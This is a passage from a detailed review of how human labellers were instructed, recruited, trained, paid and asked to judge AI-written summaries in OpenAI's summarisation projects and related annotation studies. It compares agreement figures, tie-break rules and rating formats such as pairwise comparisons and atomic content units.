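Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, simplified the list for OpenAI's next summarisation project, which employed many of the same labellers. Their system summarised short passages of a novel, joined those summaries and summarised the result, repeating the process until one summary covered the whole book. The three main qualities in the guidelines were coverage, accuracy and coherence. Labellers could also credit a summary for abstraction, which meant describing larger themes rather than listing events. This applied mainly to the later stages, and labellers decided how much it should count.

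A summary now lost credit for coverage if it omitted important details or included trivial ones, so concision no longer needed a separate entry. Wu's team also told labellers how to compare summaries of different lengths. If one had 100 tokens and the other had 200, labellers were to treat these as two budgets and choose the summary that used its budget better.

The 2020 instructions called for concision but didn't specify how much coverage a labeller should give up for it. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted their results for length, their models' advantage over the reference summaries fell by about five percentage points, though labellers still preferred the larger model's summaries in about 65% of comparisons. Wu and colleagues found that length did not significantly affect the quality ratings in their project. The budget rule may partly explain the difference, but the texts, length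 limits and models had also changed.

Other rules were quick for labellers to check. Summaries should normally use the present tense, make clear whom each pronoun refers to, mark uncertainty in square brackets and start a new line when the scene changes.

The guidelines also had to define the source. In the later stages, labellers judged a summary against the shorter summaries it was based on rather than the book. They didn't have to read the whole novel, but they had to treat mistakes in those earlier summaries as true. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The excerpt given to the model did not make this clear, and the model described the request as a marriage proposal. A labeller at the next stage would have had to count "marriage" as accurate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that letting labellers consult the original text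 might have reduced the build-up of errors.

These two closely related projects used, between them, the terms "essence", "coverage", "clarity", "coherence", "purpose" and "abstraction", and gave "accuracy" more than one meaning. Terms vary far more in the wider literature. Howcroft and colleagues (2020) found more than 200 terms for quality in the papers they reviewed for *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*. Two studies that both report "accuracy" or "coherence" scores may have asked people different questions, so readers need the definitions to compare the scores.

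### When accuracy and coverage conflict

Stiennon and colleagues include a comparison that shows how labellers can disagree when they have to work out the trade-off for themselves. A woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress on Friday. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries that she will offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming to help, by crying in front of her. She also finds it almost impossible to get her bridal party together.

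According to summary A, she is unsure whether to try on wedding dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. Summary B mentions only that she thinks she will turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose A and three chose B.

The researchers considered A inaccurate because the woman never says she has doubts about trying on dresses. They considered B accurate but thought it missed the essence of the post. They chose this example from ten comparisons on which labellers disagreed, so it illustrates the conflict but does not show how common it is.

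Two labellers drawn at random from the seven would agree in only 9 of the 21 possible pairings, or 43%, which is less than random answers would produce. Most comparisons in the project had only one label, so a pair of summaries like this would have entered the training data as a win for A or for B depending on who judged it.

The instructions could support either choice. Essence came above accuracy, which favours A, but a labeller could decide that A's error was too serious to excuse. B also has a small inaccuracy that the researchers did not mention. The woman worries that she might cry, but in B she expects to. The strict rule for ratings would limit both summaries to 5 for accuracy, so it would not clearly separate them either.

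A tie-break rule could ask labellers to work through these steps in order:

1. Look for serious errors, meaning those that would leave a reader with a false idea of what happened or what the writer wants. If only one summary has such an error, choose the other.
2. Otherwise, choose the summary that covers more of the main points.
3. If they are still level, choose the clearer one.

Under this rule, A has a serious error, because a reader would think the woman is unsure whether to try on dresses at all. B exaggerates her fear but does not misrepresent her situation in the same way, so B wins at the first step. If all seven labellers had applied the rule like this, the four who chose A would have switched to B and reversed the majority verdict.

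Someone could argue that "doubts" is a loose word for anxiety. In that case neither summary has a serious error, and A wins at the second step because it also covers the bridal party. The rule still requires judgement, but labellers now only have to decide how badly one sentence misleads, not how much accuracy matters in general. The researchers can settle that by adding this pair to the instructions as a worked example.

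If accuracy comes first, however, a summary that makes one trivial but true statement would beat a thorough one with a single serious mistake, and copying a sentence from the source would again be the safest way to win. A team could guard against this by first rejecting any summary that does not make clear what the post is about. B might then lose, since it never mentions the wedding or the dress. Either version of the instructions could produce consistent labels, but models trained on those labels would learn to write different kinds of summaries.

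The right definition of a good summary depends on the reader. OpenAI noted in its post about the 2020 project that people balance concision against coverage differently, and that the best length depends on the summary's purpose. Stiennon and colleagues had in mind a reader who sees only the summary. That reader cannot discover an error, which is a good reason to put accuracy first. Someone deciding which posts to open will soon see the original, and may benefit more from wider coverage.

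Some teams deliberately let labellers decide the trade-off between qualities. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people chose between pairs of AI-written research reports. A calibration exercise gave them a common understanding of four qualities, but the guidelines set no fixed weights because the researchers wanted the data to capture how people balance the qualities themselves. This makes sense if the labels are evidence about people's preferences. It fits less well with the 2020 project, where labellers were supposed to reach the same answers as the researchers. They had no explicit weights either, so they had to work out the researchers' weights from feedback on individual comparisons.

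### Tests of different instructions

The clearest evidence that instructions matter comes from a test on hate speech. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), researchers randomly divided 60 people into three equal groups and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group followed their own views and had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and their agreement was 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition. They tended to disagree about the same kinds of posts as the first group, which suggests that they fell back on their own views.

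The effect is large, but it concerns consistency, and detailed guidelines for a poor standard could raise agreement just as much. Hate speech may also be easier to reduce to criteria than the overall quality of a summary. The result probably applies best to questions such as whether the source supports a statement.

Examples do not necessarily make up for vague instructions. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) compared several sets of instructions on the same texts, with people marking the words that explained the answer to a question or the sentiment of a sentence. Vague instructions led to widely varying marks, and adding example annotations did not fix this. Summary projects that rely on a few lines of text and a set of worked comparisons, as OpenAI did in 2019, may have the same problem.

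Labellers seem to prefer clear, complete rules. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), people labelled images under complete rules, incomplete rules or general standards. Of those given complete rules, 56% felt that the instructions had "helped a lot", compared with 40% for incomplete rules and 43% for standards. People with complete rules also reported trouble with fewer images (14, compared with 16 for incomplete rules and 18 for standards). The low rating for incomplete rules is a reason to test a rulebook for gaps, although people's opinion of their instructions is only indirect evidence of label quality.

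Rewording the question alone may achieve less. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between paths, with nine people in each group. One group answered a question designed to make them judge a path by its regret, roughly how far it falls short of the best available choice. Their answers fitted that standard slightly better than those of a group who just said which path they preferred, but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

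The fact-checking test by Liu and colleagues points to a similar effect for summaries, though it used automatic checkers instead of labellers. Allowing outside sources improved the standing of the human summaries in the popular-science collection, even though the summaries had not changed. The definition of accuracy alone therefore affected how the human writers compared with the models.

Longer instructions are not always better. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) warns against over-complicated guidelines and against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively. It recommends asking whether a clearer task would resolve a disagreement or whether the answer depends on personal judgement. A team could test this for the tie-break rule by giving the same comparisons to two randomly chosen groups, one with the rule and one without. If agreement hardly changes, the rule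 is probably not worth the extra reading. If agreement rises, the team should also read the pairs whose majority verdict changed, because the rule may have made the labels more consistent by favouring the wrong summaries.

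## Recruiting, training and staying in contact with labellers

The 2020 instructions left labellers to learn through practice and feedback how to weigh one quality of a summary against another, so choosing labellers and giving them feedback mattered as much as the written rules. OpenAI had left most of this work to Scale AI in 2019, but its own researchers did it in 2020.

### The 2020 procedure

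By the time they recruited a large group, Stiennon and colleagues had compared many summaries and argued over their disagreements, and could teach labellers which judgements to make and explain why. OpenAI then hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling companies Scale and Lionbridge. It decided against crowdsourcing sites because it wanted a "hands-on relationship" with its labellers.

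New recruits first went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Without the reason, a labeller couldn't tell whether accuracy or brevity had decided the choice, and might draw the wrong lesson for the next post. Only recruits who met minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers stayed on, but the paper doesn't give either figure.

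The remaining labellers worked through large batches of comparisons. Some items went to several labellers, and the researchers could show them the cases on which they had disagreed. Labellers asked questions and discussed difficult comparisons with each other in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and occasionally made one-to-one video calls to talk through disagreements. From time to time, the researchers did the task themselves to measure how closely each labeller's judgements matched their own. They kept good labellers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest. These procedures were looser when the earliest labels were collected and became stricter over time.

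OpenAI paid labellers by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed one reason to rush. It had suspected that haste led the 2019 labellers to reward copied text. The minimum speed restored some of the pressure to rush, but some minimum was probably necessary because hourly pay alone gives people no reason to hurry.

### Agreement in 2019 and 2020

Labellers agreed with the researchers far more often in the second project. The figures in brackets are corrected for chance agreement, because the 2019 labellers chose among four summaries and the 2020 labellers chose between two.

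| Who agrees with whom | 2019 (Reddit, best of four) | 2020 (Reddit, better of two) |
|---|---|---|
| A labeller and a researcher | 38% ± 5 (0.17) | 77% ± 2 (0.54) |
| Two researchers | 61% ± 5 (0.48) | 73% ± 4 (0.46) |

In 2019, agreement between labellers and researchers exceeded chance by only about a third as much as agreement among researchers did. In 2020 it was slightly higher than agreement among researchers, but the difference was within the margin of error. Corrected for chance, agreement between labellers and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. That rise is more than four times its standard error, if the 2019 margins are standard errors as the 2020 ones are, so it is unlikely to be luck.

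The 77% is a favourable figure that comes only from comparisons between two summaries by the same 1.3-billion-parameter model. The team used these comparisons because researchers had labelled more of them than of any other kind. Across the reward model's training data, the team estimated agreement at 73% ± 3, or 0.46 after correction, which is still more than two and a half times the 2019 figure.

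The 2020 team also left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, which removes some of the hardest cases. Suppose these comparisons made up a share t of the total and labellers would have answered them all at random. The corrected agreement over all comparisons would then be 0.54 × (1 − t), which matches the 2019 figure when t is about 0.68. It is unlikely that either person was indifferent in two-thirds of comparisons, so the omission probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

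An easier task is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers' own corrected agreement hardly changed, even though the 2020 summaries were shorter and came from a model trained to imitate reference summaries.

The 2020 labellers also had longer instructions, worked in batches and wrote naive interpretations before reading each post. These changes could have helped labellers without helping researchers, who already knew what they were looking for.

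Asking about different qualities separately can raise agreement without extra training. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a study of chatbot answers, crowd workers agreed with each other 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When the researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately, the workers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Corrected for chance, agreement rose from 0.23 to 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety. The workers' agreement with the researchers also improved. Separately, Wu and colleagues found that their labellers agreed less when the text they had to summarise was less coherent.

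Even if training had no effect, dismissals could also have raised average agreement with the team by removing the labellers who agreed least. Stiennon's team do not report how the same labellers performed before and after training, so the size of the dismissals' effect is unknown.

A trial could separate these explanations. A team would randomly split new recruits into two groups, give both the same instructions and practice comparisons, and show only one group the researchers' choices and reasons. It would dismiss nobody until both groups had judged the same new comparisons. OpenAI's papers report no such trial, so the rise in agreement is evidence for the 2020 arrangements as a whole, not for close contact in particular.

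There is still good reason to think that feedback from researchers was important. If the 2019 Reddit labellers shared a standard that differed from the researchers', slower collection alone would not have corrected it, because Scale seldom compared the two groups' answers. Showing labellers the researchers' answers addresses this problem directly.

### Peer feedback, screening and light supervision

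Labellers can correct each other's work, as researchers do. In the 2021 book project, Wu's team often had a second labeller write detailed feedback on the first one's work and let the first labeller respond. The response is valuable because the second labeller may be the one who misread the passage. The exchange also gives researchers both labellers' reasons, whereas an ordinary disagreement gives them only the answers. However, two labellers can agree on a reading that the researchers would reject.

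The labellers again earned an hourly wage. For the final evaluation, two of them read each of 40 newly published books, which took more than 12 hours per book on average. They wrote a summary of each book before rating the models' summaries. The pairs agreed on the relative quality of the models' summaries nearly 80% of the time. Their knowledge of the book may have contributed as much to this agreement as the feedback system did, but the team did not test the system's effect separately.

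InstructGPT's developers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale after a four-part screening test. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs by quality and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. They also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. The developers asked this because they could not legally hire people by demographic group. They looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers on the flagging and ranking, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the replies. They treated these cutoffs as flexible and used their judgement to make the final choice.

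A cutoff of this kind needs a long test. Suppose a summary project requires applicants to match the researchers on 15 of 20 comparisons. Someone whose long-run agreement is 70% would pass 42% of the time, and someone whose long-run agreement is 80% would fail 20% of the time. With 100 comparisons and a pass mark of 75, these rates fall to 16% and 9%. Failing a short test is weak evidence against an applicant when the comparisons are hard. A researcher from the 2020 project, who agreed with colleagues 73% of the time, would pass the 20-comparison test only slightly more than half the time.

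InstructGPT's developers also hired a second group of labellers from the same companies without screening them. Its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (± 1.3), compared with 72.6% (± 1.5) for the screened group. Screening evidently isn't necessary for consistency, but the screening test was mainly meant to find people who noticed harmful content, and the two groups may have judged different outputs.

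Anthropic supervised its labellers more lightly, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to talk with a chatbot and pick the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also have good judgement, so they checked samples of the writing instead of the labels. They concentrated on about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data, invited the best of them to a Slack channel and kept working with them. They also hired freelancers on Upwork, with similarly brief checks.

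On about 320 comparisons, these crowd workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, or 0.26 after correction for chance. The researchers called this poor compared with OpenAI's results. Lighter supervision may be a cause, but so may the task, because a chatbot's reply has no source text to check it against and people can want quite different things from a conversation. The researchers' reward model was also several points less accurate on this sample than on the full test set, so they suspected that the sample was unusually difficult.

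The labels were useful despite the low agreement. The largest reward model, trained on the crowd workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, as one would expect if many of the workers' mistakes were random.

Anthropic's workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. The equivalent mistake with summaries would be to prefer one with a plausible detail that the source never mentions. Light supervision is therefore riskiest where wrong answers look good and checking them takes effort.

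### Experts and crowd workers

Doubts about untrained judges go back at least to Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*. They repeated part of an official evaluation in which experts had scored 100-word summaries, each covering ten news articles. They hired people on Mechanical Turk to score summaries by eight systems on 44 topics, with two people scoring each summary.

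One of the eight systems copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Both groups thought its summaries were the best written, which is unsurprising because a journalist wrote the sentences. But the experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, and the crowd workers ranked it first. Gillick and Liu concluded that the workers had trouble separating content from readability. A similar difficulty may explain why the 2019 labellers strongly preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries.

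The crowd workers also used the scale very differently from one another. Differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variation in their overall scores, and differences between systems for only 5%. For the experts, the figures were 28% and 13%. But when the same expert unknowingly scored two identical summaries, the scores matched only a little more than half the time.

The crowd workers' task was harder in one respect, because they saw two reference summaries instead of the ten articles. A better task design might have helped them. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), people checked summaries for one small fact at a time, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.76.

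By the same measure, agreement among the crowd workers in *SummEval* (2020), who scored summaries for several qualities, was 0.49, higher than the 0.41 that the project's experts achieved in their first round. Yet the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. The crowd workers' scores also looked much the same for every quality, which suggests that they gave each summary one general mark and that their moderate agreement did not reflect the specific qualities they had been asked to judge.

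*HaRiM+* (2022) defends using the experts' scores by pointing out that the experts agreed more after they received new instructions following the first round. The scores are therefore more consistent, but this does not show that they are right. Most comparisons of experts and crowds share this weakness, because they take the experts as the standard.

In *LongEval* (2023), researchers introduced errors into some summaries, so they knew the correct answers in advance, and asked people which summaries contained errors. Mechanical Turk workers got 62% right, where guessing would get about half, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.15. Freelancers from Upwork with professional writing experience got 90% right, with an agreement of 0.71. The groups came from different sites as well as different backgrounds, so writing experience may not explain the whole gap. Still, this is the clearest evidence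 here that the choice of labellers affects accuracy as well as agreement.

That test used only Mechanical Turk workers who held the site's "Master's" qualification and had had more than 90% of their previous work accepted. Gillick and Liu had required an approval rate of at least 96%, but still rejected nearly 30% of the work, mostly because workers had finished in under 25 seconds. Approval rates seem to be a weak guide to how well someone judges summaries.

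Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether a staged search on the same site could do better. They accepted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Two hundred people took part, and the search went as follows:

1. Training: workers studied definitions and examples of six qualities, then summarised the instructions in their own words.
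2. Qualification: they judged three summaries on all six qualities, and the researchers compared the answers with their own. One item contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and pick specific answers, to catch anyone who was not reading. Sixty-two people missed it. Only 26 passed the whole test, eight with no mistakes and 18 with one.
3. Endurance: the 26 could go on to rate 40 summaries for how well they captured the important information, which took about an hour. Twelve finished.

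Removing the people who missed the highlighted instruction took the least effort of any check and was one of the most useful. It raised chance-corrected agreement in the qualification test from an average of 0.25 to 0.41. The endurance stage did less to test quality, because anyone who finished it passed, but it showed who was willing to do a lot of work and provided enough ratings to distinguish their answers from random ones.

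In the endurance task, the highest agreement between any two of these workers was 0.55, while three researchers who did the same task reached only 0.27. But when Zhang, Mille and colleagues compared the workers with experts on part of the data, they found a disappointing match and concluded that the workers needed more training in correctness. A search like this can find diligent people who agree with each other, but they still need to be shown the right answers and the reasons for them.

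"Expert" is also a loose term. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) raises the question of who should count as one, and notes that most recent projects of its kind use crowd workers because they work quickly. Of the 43 papers on long summaries in LongEval's survey, 17 used experts, who were often graduate students, 10 used non-experts and 16 did not specify. An expert may be a professional writer, a subject specialist or a student who has studied summarisation systems, each with different strengths.

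Two studies of product-review summaries used experienced raters. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) describes hiring three master's students with experience in the field instead of crowd workers. For *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), three raters scored 700 summaries from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Whenever two of their scores differed by two points or more, the raters discussed them until the gap was one point or less. Average agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86.

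Agreement was certain to rise, because the procedure removed every large disagreement. The discussions may have corrected real mistakes, or the most confident rater may have persuaded the others. Researchers could test this by having raters discuss one set of summaries and then independently score another. If the raters have learned a common standard, their agreement on the new set should be higher too.

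### Pay and working conditions

Paying labellers per task rewards speed. Gillick and Liu paid seven cents for each summary. At that rate, someone who took 25 seconds per summary, the fastest pace they allowed, would have earned about $10 an hour, while someone who took five minutes would have earned 84 cents an hour.

They also tried paying ten cents and had to reject more of the work. They explained this by saying that lower pay attracts people who care less about money and are willing to take more time. The result is tentative, since they give no rejection rates for either pay level and do not say whether they assigned people at random. Higher pay per task also makes rushing more profitable, so the finding is a better argument against paying by the task than for paying less.

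Gillick and Liu also gave a few 50-cent bonuses to people who left thoughtful comments, and warned labellers that they would reject scores that deviated from other people's average. A warning like this encourages labellers to guess what others will say. If most people overlook an error in a summary, anyone who notices it has a financial reason not to lower their score.

Anthropic used both forms of payment. Its researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk was much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. Regular contact with workers helped the researchers set fair rates. When workers pointed out that slower models reduced what they could earn, the researchers raised the pay.

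The cost of finding good labellers depends partly on how much a project pays unsuccessful applicants. Zhang, Mille and colleagues spent $514 to find their 12 workers, or about $43 each. They paid $1 for the qualification task, which they counted as $2 an hour, and $7.50 an hour for the endurance task. Most of the 200 participants did not get past the qualification task. Paying everyone $7.50 an hour for both tasks would have raised the cost to about $107 per worker found, including the site's fees. That is still modest for someone who may go on to label thousands of summaries.

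Nineteen of InstructGPT's labellers answered a survey about the work. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, six found the task repetitive, and all said that the instructions were clear. They also appreciated how much the researchers communicated with them. The survey was voluntary and covered about half the team, so the least satisfied labellers may not have replied. Even so, surveys like this are an easy way to find problems that don't show up in agreement figures, such as boredom or pay too low to allow careful work.

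### Training and the range of views

One objection to the 2020 procedure is that the researchers set the standard and also judged who met it. They kept labellers who agreed with them, explained their own choices to those labellers and dismissed the ones who agreed least. This would have raised agreement even if the researchers' taste had been eccentric. A labeller with good reasons for preferring very short summaries might have learned to hide that preference or lost the job. A model trained on the labels would then reflect a small team's taste, and the high agreement would make it look as if everyone shared that taste.

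This narrowing is deliberate when a team hires labellers to extend its own judgement, in Coyne's sense, just as an editor trains a new colleague in the house style. That justifies it only where the researchers are entitled to set the standard, and OpenAI's team accepted that they would not be entitled to do so for more contested tasks.

Much of the variation among untrained labellers comes from some people not reading the instructions and others using the scale more generously, rather than from the wide range of considered views that the objection also depends on. Removing these causes makes the labels more consistent without excluding anyone's opinion about summaries.

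Light training and supervision do not guarantee a variety of views either. Anthropic hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", but about 20 people supplied most of its data. Small expert panels can be even less varied. The three raters in the 2025 study of product-review summaries were all male students aged 24 to 32 from the same research field. A team that wants many points of view has to recruit for them.

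The labellers trained in 2020 preferred lead-3 on news, which the researchers had not expected, so training had not made them simply repeat the researchers' expectations. The researchers could learn from this preference because labellers had explained their answers. They would have been much less likely to learn from it if a system had automatically rejected anyone who disagreed.

A team can check what its training teaches by testing labellers before and after on two kinds of comparison. In one, a summary contains a planted error. In the other, both summaries are accurate but emphasise different points. Labellers who get better at finding the errors have learned a skill that is useful whoever sets the standard. If they only come to agree more on which points to emphasise, they have learned the researchers' preferences, and the labels are better only if the model is meant to share them.

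## Choosing the form of the judgement and the screen it is made on

Well-trained labellers can record the same opinion of a summary in several ways. The form of the judgement affects how many summaries they can judge in an hour, how closely they agree and what researchers can do with the answers.

| Form | What one answer provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four | Three comparisons, between the winner and each of the others | No order among the other three |
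| Pair with a 9-point scale | One comparison and the labeller's confidence in it | Only one comparison for each reading of the source |
| Ratings from 1 to 7 for each quality | Separate scores for accuracy, coverage and so on | People use the scale differently |
| Full ranking of six | Fifteen comparisons | Hard to order summaries of similar quality |
| Yes/no checks of small units | The share of facts that are present or supported | No judgement of the summary as a whole |

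### Comparisons and rankings

Reading the source takes most of a labeller's time, which is a reason to show several summaries at once. Picking the best of k summaries gives k − 1 comparisons, and ranking them all gives k(k − 1)/2. Suppose a post takes 90 seconds to read and each summary takes 10. Judging a pair then takes 110 seconds and gives one comparison, while picking the best of four takes 130 seconds and gives three, or about 43 seconds each. But the three comparisons are not independent, because a labeller who misreads the post and picks the wrong winner can get all three wrong.

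Stiennon and colleagues chose pairs despite their higher cost. Their labellers used a 9-point scale that ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. The team trained the reward model only on which summary won, but the confidence marks took very little extra effort to collect and helped the team identify close calls. People differ in how readily they express confidence, so the team set a separate threshold for each labeller, above which it expected 80% agreement with the researchers.

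A ranking shows which summary people prefer but not why. Liu and colleagues therefore had labellers rate each of six summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities as well as ranking them. Labellers rated the human summaries 0.13 to 0.25 points below those of the GPT and Claude models on coherence. They still ranked the human summaries higher overall, and these were more informative, although the team argues that a single overall preference can let smooth writing hide missing information. Scoring the separate qualities may have made labellers think harder about content. Asking a second group only for the ranking could test this.

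### Why OpenAI dropped ratings from 1 to 10

An early version of OpenAI's 2019 project asked labellers to score summaries from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues expected scores to provide more information in the best case, because a 9 and a 3 show that one summary is much better than the other, while a comparison shows only that it is better. They abandoned scoring for several reasons.

Good labellers used the same scale differently. One might score three summaries 5, 6 and 8 while another gave the same three 7, 8 and 9. The researchers had to convert the scores to a common scale, but no conversion fitted exactly because each labeller also scored inconsistently.

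Scores also bunched on a few values, such as 7 and 8, which made careless work hard to detect. If trusted labellers give 45% of summaries a 7 and another 45% an 8, someone who always answers 7 without reading will be within a point of them at least 90% of the time.

Finally, the scores drifted as the policy changed during training and labellers adjusted to the new summaries, so a 7 did not mean the same thing at the end as at the start. A comparison avoids this problem because the labeller judges both summaries together, although the qualities that decide the winner can still change over time.

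The researchers also found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when giving numerical ratings, and their experiments on artificial tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. They give no agreement figures for the ratings, so the finding about consistency rests mainly on their experience.

OpenAI's 2020 project returned to ratings for evaluation. Its Reddit-trained models wrote news summaries about half as long as those of models trained on news, which made direct comparisons difficult. On Reddit, the ratings showed that the larger model trained on human judgements improved most in coverage. Labellers gave it a perfect overall score 45% of the time, against 23% for the reference summaries. Every model scored highly on coherence, so that question did little to distinguish them.

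Differences in how labellers use the rating scale matter less when systems are compared by their average ratings. If every labeller rates an equal share of each system's summaries, a harsh labeller lowers all the averages by about the same amount. This doesn't help in reward-model training, where the gap between a 6 from a harsh labeller and an 8 from a generous one can be mistaken for a difference between two summaries.

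### Checking one fact at a time

A yes/no question about a single fact leaves little room for personal scales. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* used such questions to build RoSE, a dataset of about 22,000 judged summaries by 28 systems. The researchers split each reference summary into short statements containing one fact each, which they called atomic content units. Crowd workers then marked which units appeared in a system's summary. The score is

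score = units found in the summary ÷ units in the reference.

The reference "The council rejected the plan to close the library" might yield two units: the council rejected a plan, and the plan was to close the library. The summary "The library stays open after councillors voted the proposal down" contains both. A summary that changes "rejected" to "approved" contains only the second.

The same pool of workers also scored summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 for similarity to the reference. Their agreement was 0.27, compared with 0.76 for the units. Both figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and can give partial credit for near misses. Both forms measure how much of the reference a summary contains, so this is strong evidence that the form affects agreement. Averaging many answers does not explain the difference, because agreement on individual units was still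 0.75. The two forms gave broadly similar rankings of the systems, with a correlation of 0.76 after adjusting the unit scores for length.

The method works only as well as the references. If a news highlight leaves out a key point, a summary gets no credit for including it. A summary can also contain every unit, add an invented claim and still score 100%. Ties are common when references are short. The XSum references in RoSE average fewer than five units, so one unit moves the score by more than 20 points.

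Writing the units also takes skilled labour, and the researchers' own team spent over 150 hours on the dataset. Researchers can then reuse the units to evaluate any number of new systems. *PreSumm* (2025) uses RoSE's scores as the correct answers for a model that predicts how well systems will summarise a document.

*LongEval* reverses the check by splitting the summary being judged into clauses, and annotators check whether the source supports each one. This measures accuracy instead of coverage and needs no reference. The researchers tried it on 120 summaries, averaging more than 200 words, of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three freelancers judged every clause, and the summary's score was the share of clauses they accepted. For comparison, three people rated each summary as a whole.

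On a 100-point scale, the scores from different labellers had an average standard deviation of 14.0 when they rated whole summaries and 7.8 when they judged each clause. For the stories alone, the figures were 18.5 and 6.8. These figures probably exaggerate the improvement in agreement, because averaging many yes/no answers reduces the spread even when the answers are poor. If a summary had 20 clauses and labellers tossed a coin for each, the standard deviation would be only about 11. The groups of labellers also differed, because the whole-summary ratings of the stories came from an earlier project whose labellers had helped to create the dataset.

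The clause scores also gave more precise estimates of how well automatic metrics matched human judgement. This is a better sign, because narrowing the spread of scores would not by itself improve that precision. For the biomedical articles, the uncertainty in the correlation between metrics and human judgement averaged 0.15 with clause scores and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. Both forms ranked the systems in the same order, so the advantage of checking clauses was greater precision from the same number of summaries.

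Clause checks are slow for long summaries, so *LongEval* also tested a shortcut in which each labeller judges a different random half of the clauses. The resulting scores ranked summaries much as the full scores did. Kendall's tau was 0.78 to 0.89, which means that, ignoring ties, 89% to 94% of pairs of summaries kept their order. The standard deviation between labellers rose by 30% to 40%, roughly the 41% expected from halving a random sample. When labellers judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, the scores for the biomedical articles were less consistent than whole-summary ratings.

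Checking only half of a summary's clauses suits summaries with many errors. If only one clause is false, the labeller will miss it half the time. Splitting summaries into clauses also helps little with short texts, since a one-sentence summary contains only two or three. For Reddit summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, a comparison plus one direct question about accuracy is probably more practical.

### First impressions

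Labellers can form an opinion of a summary before they know whether it is good. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* tested this by having workers score summaries by 12 systems without seeing the article. In a separate task, workers read the article and scored how well the summaries covered its important information. The table covers both tasks and the two measures based on the reference. Its last column shows how strongly the systems' average scores were related to the average length of their summaries.

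| What labellers judged | Chance-corrected agreement | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| The summary alone | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Coverage of the article | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Similarity to the reference | 0.27 | −0.55 |
| Content units | 0.76 | −0.30 (after length adjustment) |

The first two sets of system averages had a correlation of 0.93, so reading the article barely changed which systems scored highest. Among four workers who had each judged about 20 examples, a worker's coverage scores correlated more strongly with their own scores given without the article (0.40) than with other people's coverage scores (0.19).

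This does not prove that the workers ignored the article, since a full, clear summary often has good coverage and someone who likes it on sight may be right. The analysis also covers only four people. But the finding suggests that some of the disagreement on coverage comes from stable personal tastes rather than random noise.

In a test against three other models, GPT-3's summaries scored highest whether or not the workers saw the article, but contained the fewest content units from the reference summaries. The scores alone cannot show whether the workers liked the style and did not notice what was missing, or the references covered the wrong points.

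A team can estimate the effect of first impressions by showing some of its summary pairs to a second group without the source. If this group agrees with the people who read the source almost as often as those people agree with each other, the source is having little influence on their choices. The team should then use more pairs in which the better-sounding summary is wrong or leaves something out.

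### Naive interpretations

Stiennon and colleagues used first readings differently, to expose ambiguity. Their labellers noted what each summary seemed to say before they saw the post, because someone who already knows the story tends to fill in gaps without noticing. The 20-year-old, for example, once had a girlfriend for three years without going on dates, and is about to go on a beach date with someone he met a few days ago. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship". A reader who sees only this might think that he has recently ended a three-year relationship, or that he is taking his girlfriend of three years on their first proper date. A labeller who had read the post first would probably understand the line at once and overrate its clarity.

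The team found the notes helpful but reports no test of judgements with and without them. The notes take time, and reading the summaries first may bias labellers, since the RoSE results suggest that early impressions can persist. Asking labellers what a summary means, rather than whether they like it, may reduce that risk. A trial could randomly assign labellers to write notes or go straight to the comparison, using pairs in which one summary would mislead someone who hasn't read the post. The notes would be worth the time if they helped labellers reject the misleading summary more often.

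### Testing the screen

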